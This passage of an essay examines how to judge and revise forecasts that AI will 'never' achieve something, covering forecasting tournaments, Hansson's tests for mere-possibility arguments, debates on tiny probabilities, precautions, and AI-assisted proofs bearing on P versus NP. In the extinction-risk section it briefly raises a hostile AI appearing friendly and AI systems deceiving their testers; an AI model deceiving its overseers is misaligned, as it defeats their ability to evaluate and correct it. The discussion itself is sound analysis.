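However, there are exceptions on both sides. Results on SWE-bench Verified are very easy to check, but scores rose more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. AI companies' revenue depends on deployment, but forecasters underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Software can spread very quickly when people already own the device it runs on. LeCun recalls in an interview (LeCun and Manyika 2026) that practically every speech recogniser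 on a mobile phone used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement.

The useful division is probably between things that need only software and things that also need new machines, laws or habits. But this division may partly reflect which forecasts people can score. Benchmarks give clear results within a year or two, so researchers ask about them and can see when a sceptic was wrong. The claim that no machine will ever give wise advice may be just as wrong, but no score will show it. The evidence for slow progress in robotics also relies heavily on Brooks, who scores his own forecasts.

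### From a few years to centuries

The tournament was partly meant to test whether accuracy over a few years shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. So far, short-term accuracy has not shown this. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100.

A forecast can be wrong about when something will happen without being wrong about whether it can happen. The researchers who expected an AI to solve a great mathematical problem in about 2054 were off by 28 years, but they never said that it could not happen. Their error is a reason to expect other advances in mathematics sooner. It is weak evidence about whether machines will ever be conscious, or whether people will ever put them in charge of a country.

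How much a surprise should move somebody who says "never" depends on their reason for saying it. Suppose that two sceptics each give a 50% probability to the claim that AI will never match human thought. The first believes that machines can only repeat what is in their training material, and so would have given an AI only a 5% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 if the claim was true, against 20% if it was false. After the gold medal, Bayes' rule lowers this sceptic's probability for "never" to

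0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

The second sceptic thinks that human thought requires a living body. That has no bearing on Olympiad problems, so this sceptic gave the medal a 20% chance whether or not the claim was true, and still gives the claim a 50% chance. Both sceptics have seen the same result, and neither is being unreasonable. But the second has to accept that success at mathematics could never have counted against the claim.

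Nearly all of these results also come from an unusual period, 2022 to 2026, when progress was speeding up. A scorer working in another period could have found the opposite pattern. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Someone scoring AI forecasts in 1985 would have found that the optimists had been wrong and the people who said "not soon" had been right, and might have concluded, just as hastily, that AI always falls short of expectations.

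The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts gave it 9%.

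## When a bare possibility should affect a decision

Step 5 of the "never say never" reply goes from "nobody can rule this out" to "so people must take it seriously". Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff took this step in a 2007 book on the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. They noted that people once thought telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers impossible or impractical, and suggested treating most imagined technologies as "reasonable until proven otherwise". They added that if a policy had even a bare possibility of leading to a devastating war, people should seriously consider that possibility "no matter how remote". Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), quotes the passage as a mere possibility argument and says that many such possibilities are irrelevant to practical decisions.

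### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, gives the argument a negative and a positive form:

- **Negative:** A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so nobody should do A.
- **Positive:** A can lead to B, and B would be good, so somebody should do A.

An argument from a bare possibility can be sound. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it might be loaded. Nobody has reason to believe it is, but he should still put it down, because he would lose nothing by doing so and everybody knows how a loaded pistol would kill him.

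Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might prove toxic after years of use. This argument has the same form, but Hansson finds it much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

The main trouble with mere possibility arguments is that people can invent an unlimited number of them. Almost any action might start a social conflict that ends in war, and so might doing nothing. If a person acts on the possibilities that others happen to mention, the decision therefore depends on what those people thought of. People also tend to pick the possibilities that support what they already believe.

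### Hansson's two tests

Hansson proposes two tests to guard against these mistakes. One, the **test of alternative effects**, is to check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that is at least as important. For example, brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also let disabled people move again.

The **test of alternative causes** is whether the effect, or something equally important, is just as plausible without the action. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a growing gap between people who have it and people who do not. Hansson answers that any useful new technology could create such a gap, including those that would be funded in its place. He applies the test to hopes too. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, so without a credible outline of a solution, the hope is a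 reason to fund research in general.

Hansson treats two possibilities as tied when nobody can say which is more plausible, and a tie is enough for an argument to fail a test. A tie only cancels the argument, so if an action might do great harm but might equally well do great good, neither possibility is a reason for or against it.

Evidence can favor one possibility over its opposite or confirm that a possibility deserves no weight. Scientists cannot prove that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine never contributes to any child's autism. But Hansson points out that researchers have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and that nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. That leaves only a bare possibility. In the same sense, eating ice cream with strawberries could contribute to autism, or the vaccine could protect against it.

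### "AI could end humanity" and "AI could end disease"

As bare possibilities, the greatest fear about AI and one of the greatest hopes both fail Hansson's tests.

| Argument | Alternative effect | Alternative cause |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could end humanity, so nobody should build it | It could save humanity, for example by stopping an engineered pandemic | A nuclear war or a pandemic could end humanity without it |
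| Advanced AI could end disease, so people should build it | It could help somebody design new diseases | Biologists could end disease without it |

A defender of the argument about extinction needs evidence that advanced AI is more likely to destroy humanity than to save it. Bostrom's point that a hostile AI would gain by seeming friendly is a start, because it describes a mechanism. Evidence that real systems deceive their testers, and that developers cannot train this out of them, would strengthen the case. The defender also has to show that extinction is more likely with advanced AI than without it. This comparison is fairly easy for natural dangers such as asteroids. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, and the chance of that would be below one in a trillion if natural dangers carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century. As with the particle accelerators, though, survival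 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics have no comparably long record, so comparing them with AI takes more judgement.

The argument about disease needs a credible account of how advanced AI would produce cures. The account would be more credible if drugs designed by AI succeeded in clinical trials more often than other drugs. But its defender must also explain why the cures require *advanced* AI. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not raise fears of an AI takeover. If specialised tools like it could deliver most of the cures, the hope of ending disease would be a reason to build more of those tools.

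The results also depend on which action people are considering. "Build advanced AI as fast as possible" and "build it slowly, with thorough testing" might both end disease, so the hope of ending disease is a reason to choose the faster plan only if the delay matters. Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, argues that fear of very improbable harms should not delay AI's expected benefits, and that it is rational to expect people to solve the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence. This is a good argument for speed if he is right about both likelihoods, but claims about what will probably happen need more support than the possibility of a cure.

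Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments like Hansson's "weak and preliminary" because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. This description is fair, since Hansson's tests remove arguments that would apply equally well to the opposite conclusion but do not measure the strength of the arguments that remain. Hansson himself calls the tests only a beginning.

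### The five-step procedure

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a longer procedure:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists evaluate them, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by asking whether they are new, whether they have no limits in space or time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
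5. Imagine looking back on each option from each of its possible outcomes, and look for one that would be defensible in retrospect.

Human extinction is a very serious possibility by the standards in step 4, because it would be worldwide and permanent. But people can make up an equally serious danger about almost anything, so the earlier steps matter. In 1969, for example, some people feared that polywater, a supposed form of water, would turn all the world's ordinary water into polywater and destroy all life. That possibility fails at step 2, despite its severity, because polywater's alleged properties made little sense chemically and scientists soon showed that it did not exist.

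Step 5, which Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, is to judge each decision by the information available when it was made. His example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and loses has no apple, but can still defend the choice. Similarly, a company that released an AI system after careful testing might be able to defend its decision even if the system later did harm, but a company that had skipped an inexpensive test could not easily do so.

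### Can a 1% chance settle the matter?

Hansson's tests are for decisions in which nobody can give useful probabilities. Many people who worry about AI do give probabilities, and argue that even a small one is enough to affect a decision. The philosophers Richard Yetter-Chappell and David Thorstad disagree about this argument in their dispute over longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the very distant future should often decide what people do now.

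In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) considers a person who gives 99% probability to a model of the future in which little is at stake and 1% to a model in which an enormous amount is at stake. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Chappell argues that the stakes for this person are high in expectation, because the 1% model contributes far more to that sum than the 99% model does.

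Suppose that a charity can save 1,000 lives for certain, or spend the same money on AI safety work that saves nobody unless a high-stakes model is correct. The expected number of lives saved by the safety work is:

| Lives saved if the high-stakes model is correct | Credence of 1% | Credence of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 8 billion | 80 million | 8 |
| 10¹⁵, counting future people | 10 trillion | 1 million |

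If the high-stakes model has a 1% chance of being right, the safety work does better than saving 1,000 lives for certain in every row, but if the chance is one in a billion, it does better only in the last row. So a critic has to show more than that the high-stakes model is probably wrong. Raising confidence in the low-stakes model from 99% to 99.9% only divides the figures in the middle column by ten.

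Chappell allows one exception, when another possibility reverses the stakes and cancels the benefit. If the safety work had a 1% chance of saving 8 billion lives and an equal chance of causing 8 billion deaths, its expected benefit would be zero. This is a numerical version of Hansson's test of alternative effects. In reply to a reader, Chappell also says that a 1% chance of enormous stakes counts heavily on its own, but that other stakes may outweigh it.

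Chappell's targets included Thorstad's work on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, is high now but will fall and stay low. The hypothesis matters because preventing one disaster achieves much less if another soon follows. Thorstad had concluded that the hypothesis is probably false. Chappell objected that it could still dominate the expected value calculation.

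### Thorstad's objections

In *Epistemics* (Part 10, December 2025), Thorstad describes an argument he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". A critic says that a claim is initially implausible and lacks enough evidence. The defender disputes neither point, but gives the claim a probability such as 1% and says that this is enough to matter. One of Thorstad's examples comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who starts from an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. He reasons that if this estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸.

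Thorstad objects that anybody can make up more claims with enormous stakes. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief might bring an infinite reward. A well-known reply is that some other god might punish believers forever. Thorstad similarly invents a "time of carols", in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would readily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He says people should answer such claims by arguing that they are implausible, because otherwise the two sides could go on naming rival futures forever.

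He adds that most of these claims must have tiny probabilities, since they cannot be true together. At most 100 mutually exclusive futures can have a probability of 1% each, and people can describe far more than 100. The time of perils hypothesis, in the versions behind very high estimates of value, also combines several claims:

- Existential risk is now about 10% to 20% a century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
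- It will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low for a million or even a billion years.

If the first claim had a 10% chance of being true, and each later claim had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be one in 10,000. Thorstad gives no exact figure, but says it is not obvious that the probability is anywhere near 1%, or even one in 100,000.

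### What the two philosophers disagree about

In comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used the numbers as illustrations. He was criticising what he calls the "best model fallacy", which is working out which model is most likely to be true and then calculating as if it were certain. He accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly small credence when they sincerely think the evidence warrants it. He thinks the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils.

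Chappell is right that a reader who learns only that a hypothesis is "probably false" does not know whether its probability is 40% or one in a trillion, and that the right decision may depend on which it is. Thorstad is right that this does not show that the probability is 1%. The two points are compatible, so the disagreement is about how likely the hypothesis is.

Rival futures cannot all have a 1% probability, but "existential risk will fall" could still be at least that likely, because it covers a vast number of more detailed futures whose probabilities add up. Unlike with the carols, there is also a reason to expect this outcome, since people want to survive and will try to reduce the risk.

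One of Chappell's readers suggested that Chappell's side could be accused of overconfidence too, because anyone who expects humanity to last a very long time must give extinction a tiny probability in each distant century. The reader withdrew this objection after realising that the risk could fall quite slowly. If the risk in century N, given that humanity reaches it, is 1/(10N), then it is 10% in this century and still 0.2% in the fiftieth, which does not sound overconfident. Yet the chance of surviving a million centuries is about 24%. Humanity could therefore last a very long time without a sudden fall in risk, but we would still need evidence that the risk will fall at all.

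### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks that people who make strong and implausible claims about the future should support them with extensive argument. Chappell answers that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible. He reads Thorstad as assuming that nobody could settle other star systems within 2,000 years, which he considers far too confident. He thinks neither side's starting probabilities should be presumed correct by default, and anyone who wants to persuade an opponent has to offer an argument.

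The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had made a similar point about superintelligence. Häggström (2017) describes a seminar at which two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, criticised people who worry about it. He compares the hypothesis that superintelligence is too hard for people to achieve by 2100 with the hypothesis that it is within their reach by then if progress continues. By his account, his colleagues would accept the first hypothesis until somebody built a superintelligence, and dismissed all evidence against it as "mere logical possibility", the phrase Floridi used in his complaint about "could".

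Häggström answers that an opponent could argue the reverse. If superintelligence is too hard to achieve, there must be some obstacle, and until somebody identifies it, the opponent could insist that superintelligence is within reach. He considers both positions equally arbitrary and would treat the two hypotheses symmetrically. He traces the mistake to a misuse of Popper's point that observation can refute some claims but never prove them, but that point has no bearing on how likely the claims are.

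Dubhashi replied that he also ignored the chance of a black hole at CERN destroying the world. Häggström answered that physicists had given strong arguments that the collider was safe, and nobody had done the same for AI. This is a good answer, but a lack of proof that AI is safe does not make disaster likely. Treating two hypotheses symmetrically means holding the evidence for both to the same standard, not giving each a 50% probability.

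A burden of proof makes more sense as a rule for decisions than as a rule for beliefs. Regulators make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, because approving a harmful drug can be worse than delaying a good one. This rule applies even to a medicine that is probably harmless. According to Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022), policy-makers facing inconclusive science use "arguments from ignorance", which treat the lack of proof for one answer as support for another. Such an argument can justify caution while tests continue, but it is poor evidence of what the tests will find.

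### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some writers propose ignoring probabilities below a threshold so that tiny ones don't dominate decisions. Thorstad lists three such thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet set his at around one in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel set his at one in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton set a far lower one, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row.

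The usual reason for ignoring probabilities below some threshold is a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger offers to use magic powers to give you a trillion years of happy life if you hand over your wallet. If you give this a fixed probability above zero, however small, the stranger can always promise enough years to make the deal look worthwhile. With a threshold, you can refuse whatever the stranger promises. Chappell prefers to let the probability fall as the promise grows, which also blocks the mugging without a fixed cut-off.

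The main objection to thresholds is that the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% probability and could happen in 10¹⁴ equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold, so a person who considered them one by one would ignore a 1% risk.

Dividing up the choices causes the same problem. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, note that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that wearing a seat belt on such a drive is not fanatical. Somebody who drives 500 miles a week for 50 years runs this risk 2,600 times, which adds up to about 0.26%. A driver who applied Condorcet's threshold to each week separately would ignore the risk every time and never wear a seat belt.

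A defender of thresholds can answer that they should apply to whole policies, such as always wearing a seat belt. This works well for one driver, but it is often unclear what counts as the whole policy. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, which is ten times Borel's threshold. If ten million people give $100 each, and each gift has an equal share of the effect, one gift has a chance of only 10⁻¹². Under Borel's rule, every donor should then ignore the catastrophe, but a government spending the same total should take it seriously.

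Even so, Thorstad thinks that thresholds may count against longtermism, because its defenders repeatedly rely on small probabilities. They may assign 1% each to a claim about the future, a claim about what AI will do, and a theory of rational choice. If an argument needs eight such claims, and each has a 1% chance given the others, the probability that all of them are true is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below Monton's threshold.

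In *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016), Hansson objects to any rule that always excludes one type of information, because what people can safely ignore differs between decisions. He also shows how unreliable estimates of rare events can be. An influential 1975 report predicted one core meltdown for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the time Hansson wrote, the world's reactors had run for a total of about 15,000 years and had ten meltdowns, or one every 1,500 years. When an estimate is just below a threshold, the true probability may therefore be well above it. For estimates as low as Monton's threshold, the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, which Ord and colleagues built into their formula, will usually be much larger than the estimate.

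### Decisions that need no exact figure

Many practical decisions do not depend on the exact probability. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event occurred. Judged by expected value, it is worth taking whenever the probability p of the event satisfies

p > C / L

The reader from earlier in the report put the probability of some AI outcome between 0.5% and 12%. Suppose that outcome would cause a loss of $1 billion.

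| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if p is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | Take it |
| $50 million | 5% | Depends on a better estimate |
| $200 million | 20% | Do not take it |

More research on the probability would help only in the middle row. In the pistol example, the precaution takes almost no effort, so almost any probability is enough to justify it. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn write in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that decision-makers often have good reason to act before scientists know the probabilities. The reason to act is clearest when a precaution takes little money or effort and people can undo it if they turn out to be wrong.

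A bare possibility of harm from AI can justify modest precautions, which might include keeping records of what a system does, making sure that people can switch it off, and releasing it to a few users first. Modest steps can also be justified by a possible benefit, such as a small laboratory test of a drug that an AI system has suggested. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could deprive people of enormous benefits, and nobody can recall the copies of a powerful system once it has been published for anyone to copy, so both decisions need evidence about how likely the harms and benefits are.

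Many cheap precautions can be expensive in total. Ten thousand of them at $1 million each cost $10 billion, and people can always think of more dangers. So even a cheap precaution should pass Hansson's tests, and a precaution against AI should address a danger that AI makes more likely.

Precautions can also outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made lifelong bans unnecessary, but many countries still had them in 2020, when Hansson described the case. By contrast, genetic engineers voluntarily suspended some experiments with modified DNA in July 1974 and resumed them under agreed safeguards after a conference in February 1975. A precaution against an uncertain danger from AI is easier to reverse if the people who adopt it set a date for reviewing it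 and say what evidence would justify ending it.

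## How to state and revise a forecast that something will not happen

In December 2026 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow repeated a forecast about P versus NP, the best-known open question in his field. He wrote that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Eight days earlier another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, had felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

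NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. The question is whether the two classes are the same (P = NP) or some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find (P ≠ NP).

Someone who wants to say "never" or "not in my lifetime" in a form that other people can check and use can take six steps:

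1. Define the event, and say who will decide whether it has happened.
2. Separate what an AI system can do from what people do with it, and from what happens as a result.
3. Replace "never" with probabilities for several dates and one for "not ever".
4. Name the ground for the forecast.
5. Say in advance which observations would raise the probability, and by roughly how much.
6. Say which plans will treat the outcome as excluded.

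### What would count as a proof

A forecaster who leaves the event vague can decide afterwards that it has not happened, even without meaning to cheat. Fortnow's forecast leaves open which result would count and who would have to prove it. In June, Fortnow (2026), in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, doubted that he would see a proof in either direction, while the December version seems to be about P ≠ NP alone. The December forecast covers people and machines, but in November he wrote only that the problem needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". If mathematicians proved P ≠ NP with a lot of help from AI, the December forecast would be wrong, but the November one might still be right.

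The forecast also needs to define what counts as an accepted proof that P ≠ NP. AI companies now often publish their proofs with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. But Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that people can translate a theorem into Lean wrongly, in which case Lean verifies a different theorem. A workable definition would require that Lean accept the proof and that a panel named in advance agree that the Lean version states P ≠ NP. A calendar date is also easier to score than a lifetime, because nobody knows when a lifetime will end.

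The second step hardly matters for P versus NP, because AI companies are eager to publish any proof their systems find, but it matters a great deal for the claim that AI will never replace judges. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that by 2040 AI will be able to decide ordinary cases as well as judges do, a 10% chance that a particular country will then allow AI to decide them, and a 50% chance that the country will then employ far fewer judges. The chance of all three is 4%. Even if news that AI has become excellent at law raised the first probability to 100%, the total would rise only to 5%. A forecaster who doesn't separate the stages is likely to overreact to such news.

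### True, provable, and proved by a date

"Not in my lifetime" combines three questions about P ≠ NP, which a forecaster can answer one at a time:

P(proof by year T) = P(true) × P(provable, if true) × P(found by T, if provable)

Two experts believe that P ≠ NP. Fortnow believes it firmly but gives no probability, and Aaronson (2026) puts the probability at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

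The second question arises because a true statement may have no proof from the axioms that mathematicians normally use. For example, the Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a simple computing machine with n internal states can run before it stops. Every BB(n) is a definite whole number, but *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a proof that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the value of BB(230). In *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, Aaronson had surveyed whether P versus NP could also be impossible to settle from the axioms. Nobody has shown that it is, and in *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP* he later called it reasonable to conjecture that P ≠ NP is both true and provable.

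People can differ enormously on the third question. The table compares two imaginary forecasters, a sceptic and an optimist. Both give P ≠ NP a 96% chance of being true and a 95% chance of being provable if it is true, so neither can give more than about a 91% chance that anybody ever proves it. Assuming a proof exists, the sceptic gives a 2% chance that somebody finds it by 2030, 6% by 2040, 15% by 2060 and 60% ever. The optimist gives 50%, 75%, 88% and 97%.

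| Proof of P ≠ NP | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 2% | 46% |
| By the end of 2040 | 5% | 68% |
| By the end of 2060 | 14% | 80% |
| After 2060 | 41% | 8% |
| Not ever | 45% | 12% |

The sceptic thinks a proof that P ≠ NP is very unlikely by 2060, but slightly more likely than not to come eventually. Saying only "never" would have hidden this. "Never" could also turn out to be right because P = NP, because P ≠ NP is true but has no proof, or because a proof exists but nobody finds it. Evidence about one of these possibilities may have no bearing on the other two.

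### The ground for "not in my lifetime"

Stating the reason for a forecast tells other people what could overturn it. Fortnow's reason is mainly that nobody has a method, which is much weaker than a proof or a law of nature. To prove P ≠ NP, somebody must show that every fast algorithm fails, including infinitely many that nobody has thought of. Fortnow borrows a strange algorithm from Gasarch that looks for a group of friends by turning the friendship network into a matrix, computing a list of numbers called its eigenvalues, and checking whether two of them at prime-numbered positions are far enough apart. This doesn't work, but a proof has to show that it fails, along with every other fast algorithm.

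A reader answered that Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable is short, even though it also had to exclude infinitely many programs. Another replied that Turing excluded all programs, however long they take, which is much easier than excluding only the fast ones. Fortnow's reason still holds after this exchange, but as a claim about difficulty.

Part of his case rests on theorems. Researchers have studied imaginary computers that can consult an oracle, which instantly answers one kind of question. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. So an argument that would work equally well with every oracle cannot settle whether P equals NP, and this rules out many familiar techniques. Such a theorem justifies saying "never" only about the methods it covers.

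Two of the supporting reasons Fortnow gave in June no longer held by the end of the year. He saw a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved by June and the Millennium Prize Problems, and he could not get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. By the end of November, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, both Millennium problems, with Lean versions of the proofs. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that his beliefs about P versus NP had not wavered. That is consistent if his forecast had always rested almost entirely on the difficulty of the problem, but someone who loses two reasons for a forecast should usually become at least a little less confident in it.

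### Observations named in advance

Forecasters who have not committed themselves beforehand can explain away almost any surprise. Fortnow came close to committing himself in June, when he suggested that anyone attempting P versus NP should first try something simpler and named two problems. One is to show that any algorithm that relies on coin tosses can be replaced by one that does not and that runs in less than exponential time. The other concerns SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. The task is to show that no algorithm solves SAT in time proportional to the square of the formula's length. Fortnow called both problems "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP and predicted that people would fail at them too.

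A proof of either would therefore show that he had underestimated what people and machines can do. He did not say how much it would change his forecast, but the sceptic in the table can calculate the effect on their own. Suppose the sceptic thinks that somebody has a 40% chance of proving the SAT result by the end of 2030 if a proof of P ≠ NP is coming by 2060, and a 10% chance if it is not. Seeing the SAT result proved would quadruple the odds that P ≠ NP is proved by 2060, raising the probability from 14% to about 39%. If 2030 ends without the SAT result, the probability should fall to about 10%. If an observation would raise a probability, its absence must lower that probability at least slightly, and writing down both figures keeps a forecaster from counting only one of the two outcomes.

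Similar forecasts have recently failed. In January 2026 Gasarch predicted that it would take 10 to 20 years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. OpenAI published a proof that October. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky adds that people had long named its proof as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, which makes it a rare case of an observation chosen in advance.

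*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes failed forecasts of the kind Fortnow is making. One concerns how many colours are needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. OpenAI's model proved that five are not enough. It took an entirely different approach from the one Gasarch had assumed, building on an existing idea about colourings rather than finding a bigger version of the network of points that people had used to rule out four colours. This counts against the view that AI cannot come up with new techniques. But the paper is a list of successes, and Fortnow noted in June that for every proof by AI there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress.

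### What the proofs of VP ≠ VNP should change

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a close relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, they are:

- determinant = *ad* − *bc*
- permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, the permanent and the determinant both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives some products a minus sign. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13-by-13 table has more than six billion such products. Mathematicians know shortcuts for computing the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires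 grows faster than *n*ᵏ for every fixed *k*, where *n* is the number of rows.

Anthropic's proof, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that the permanent requires at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant. Since *n*ᵏ equals 2^(k × log n), the first expression overtakes the second as soon as the cube root of log *n* exceeds *k*/*c*. That happens eventually for every *k*, which is what Valiant conjectured.

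VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. The proofs cover only computations that use additions and multiplications, while an ordinary program can perform any operation on its data. The proofs are still relevant to each of the three questions.

Aaronson lowered his credence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in the autumn, after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for a standard version of SAT takes exponential time. The VP ≠ VNP result then raised it to 96%, a change in odds from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1. The small increase makes sense because nearly everybody expected that result, so learning that it was true can't teach them much.

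The refutations may deserve more weight. In *A More Impressive Use of AI then Proving the Unique Game Conjecture*, Gasarch (2026) looks back at his reasons for believing P ≠ NP and three other conjectures that certain problems have no faster algorithms. One reason he believed all four was that many people had looked for such algorithms and failed. AI refuted the other three within about a month. But it refuted one of them only narrowly, with an algorithm that took time *n*^1.9992 where the conjecture had said that nothing could do significantly better than *n*². P ≠ NP has far more room for error, since a faster algorithm refutes it only if its running time stays below some fixed power of *n*. Gasarch also had an extra reason to believe P ≠ NP, which was that a fast algorithm for SAT would solve every other problem in NP.

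The probability that P ≠ NP is provable should rise slightly, because its nearest algebraic relative turned out to have a proof. Both companies' proofs end with diagonalization, the old technique of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow had written in June that diagonalization would not settle P versus NP, but it may work in combination with other techniques. Aaronson says the new proofs first do a difficult kind of "compression", and he thinks diagonalization lets them avoid another well-known barrier.

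The effect should be largest on forecasts of whether somebody will prove P ≠ NP by a given date, because researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Years earlier, Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, had called Ketan Mulmuley's programme, which uses advanced algebra and geometry, the only approach that even tried to deal with the biggest obstacle, but the new proofs do not use it. A day after they appeared, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he had never expected proving a limit of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

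This helps explain why two experts can see the same results and disagree. Suppose each had given a 10% chance to a proof by 2040. One thinks the November results were eight times as likely if such a proof is coming as if it is not, and moves to 47%. The other thinks work on additions and multiplications is weak evidence about programs in general, puts the ratio at only 1.5, and moves to 14%. Fortnow's view in June was close to the second expert's, since he wrote that algebraic and similar approaches had got stuck far below the full power of fast algorithms.

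A reader of Fortnow's December post reasonably objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, so anyone confident that it will not settle P versus NP should be equally confident that people would not have done so in hundreds of years. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to "many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because there is too much to do on the way. But that is a claim about how much work remains, and if AI did fifty years' worth of research every year, it would do a thousand years' worth in twenty. His argument supports a low probability that AI will settle the problem by 2030, but he needs a further argument to keep that probability low for decades. Aaronson's feeling is also hard to score, because he asks whether the proof will come tomorrow, next month or in a year, and answers that nobody knows.

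### Very small probabilities

Most people can handle a probability like 2%, which a sceptic might give. Many "never" forecasts need much smaller probabilities, and people's estimates of those depend heavily on how they are asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, tested this by asking members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of a few per cent. Others first saw the probabilities of some rare events and could answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 30 million, roughly a million times lower.

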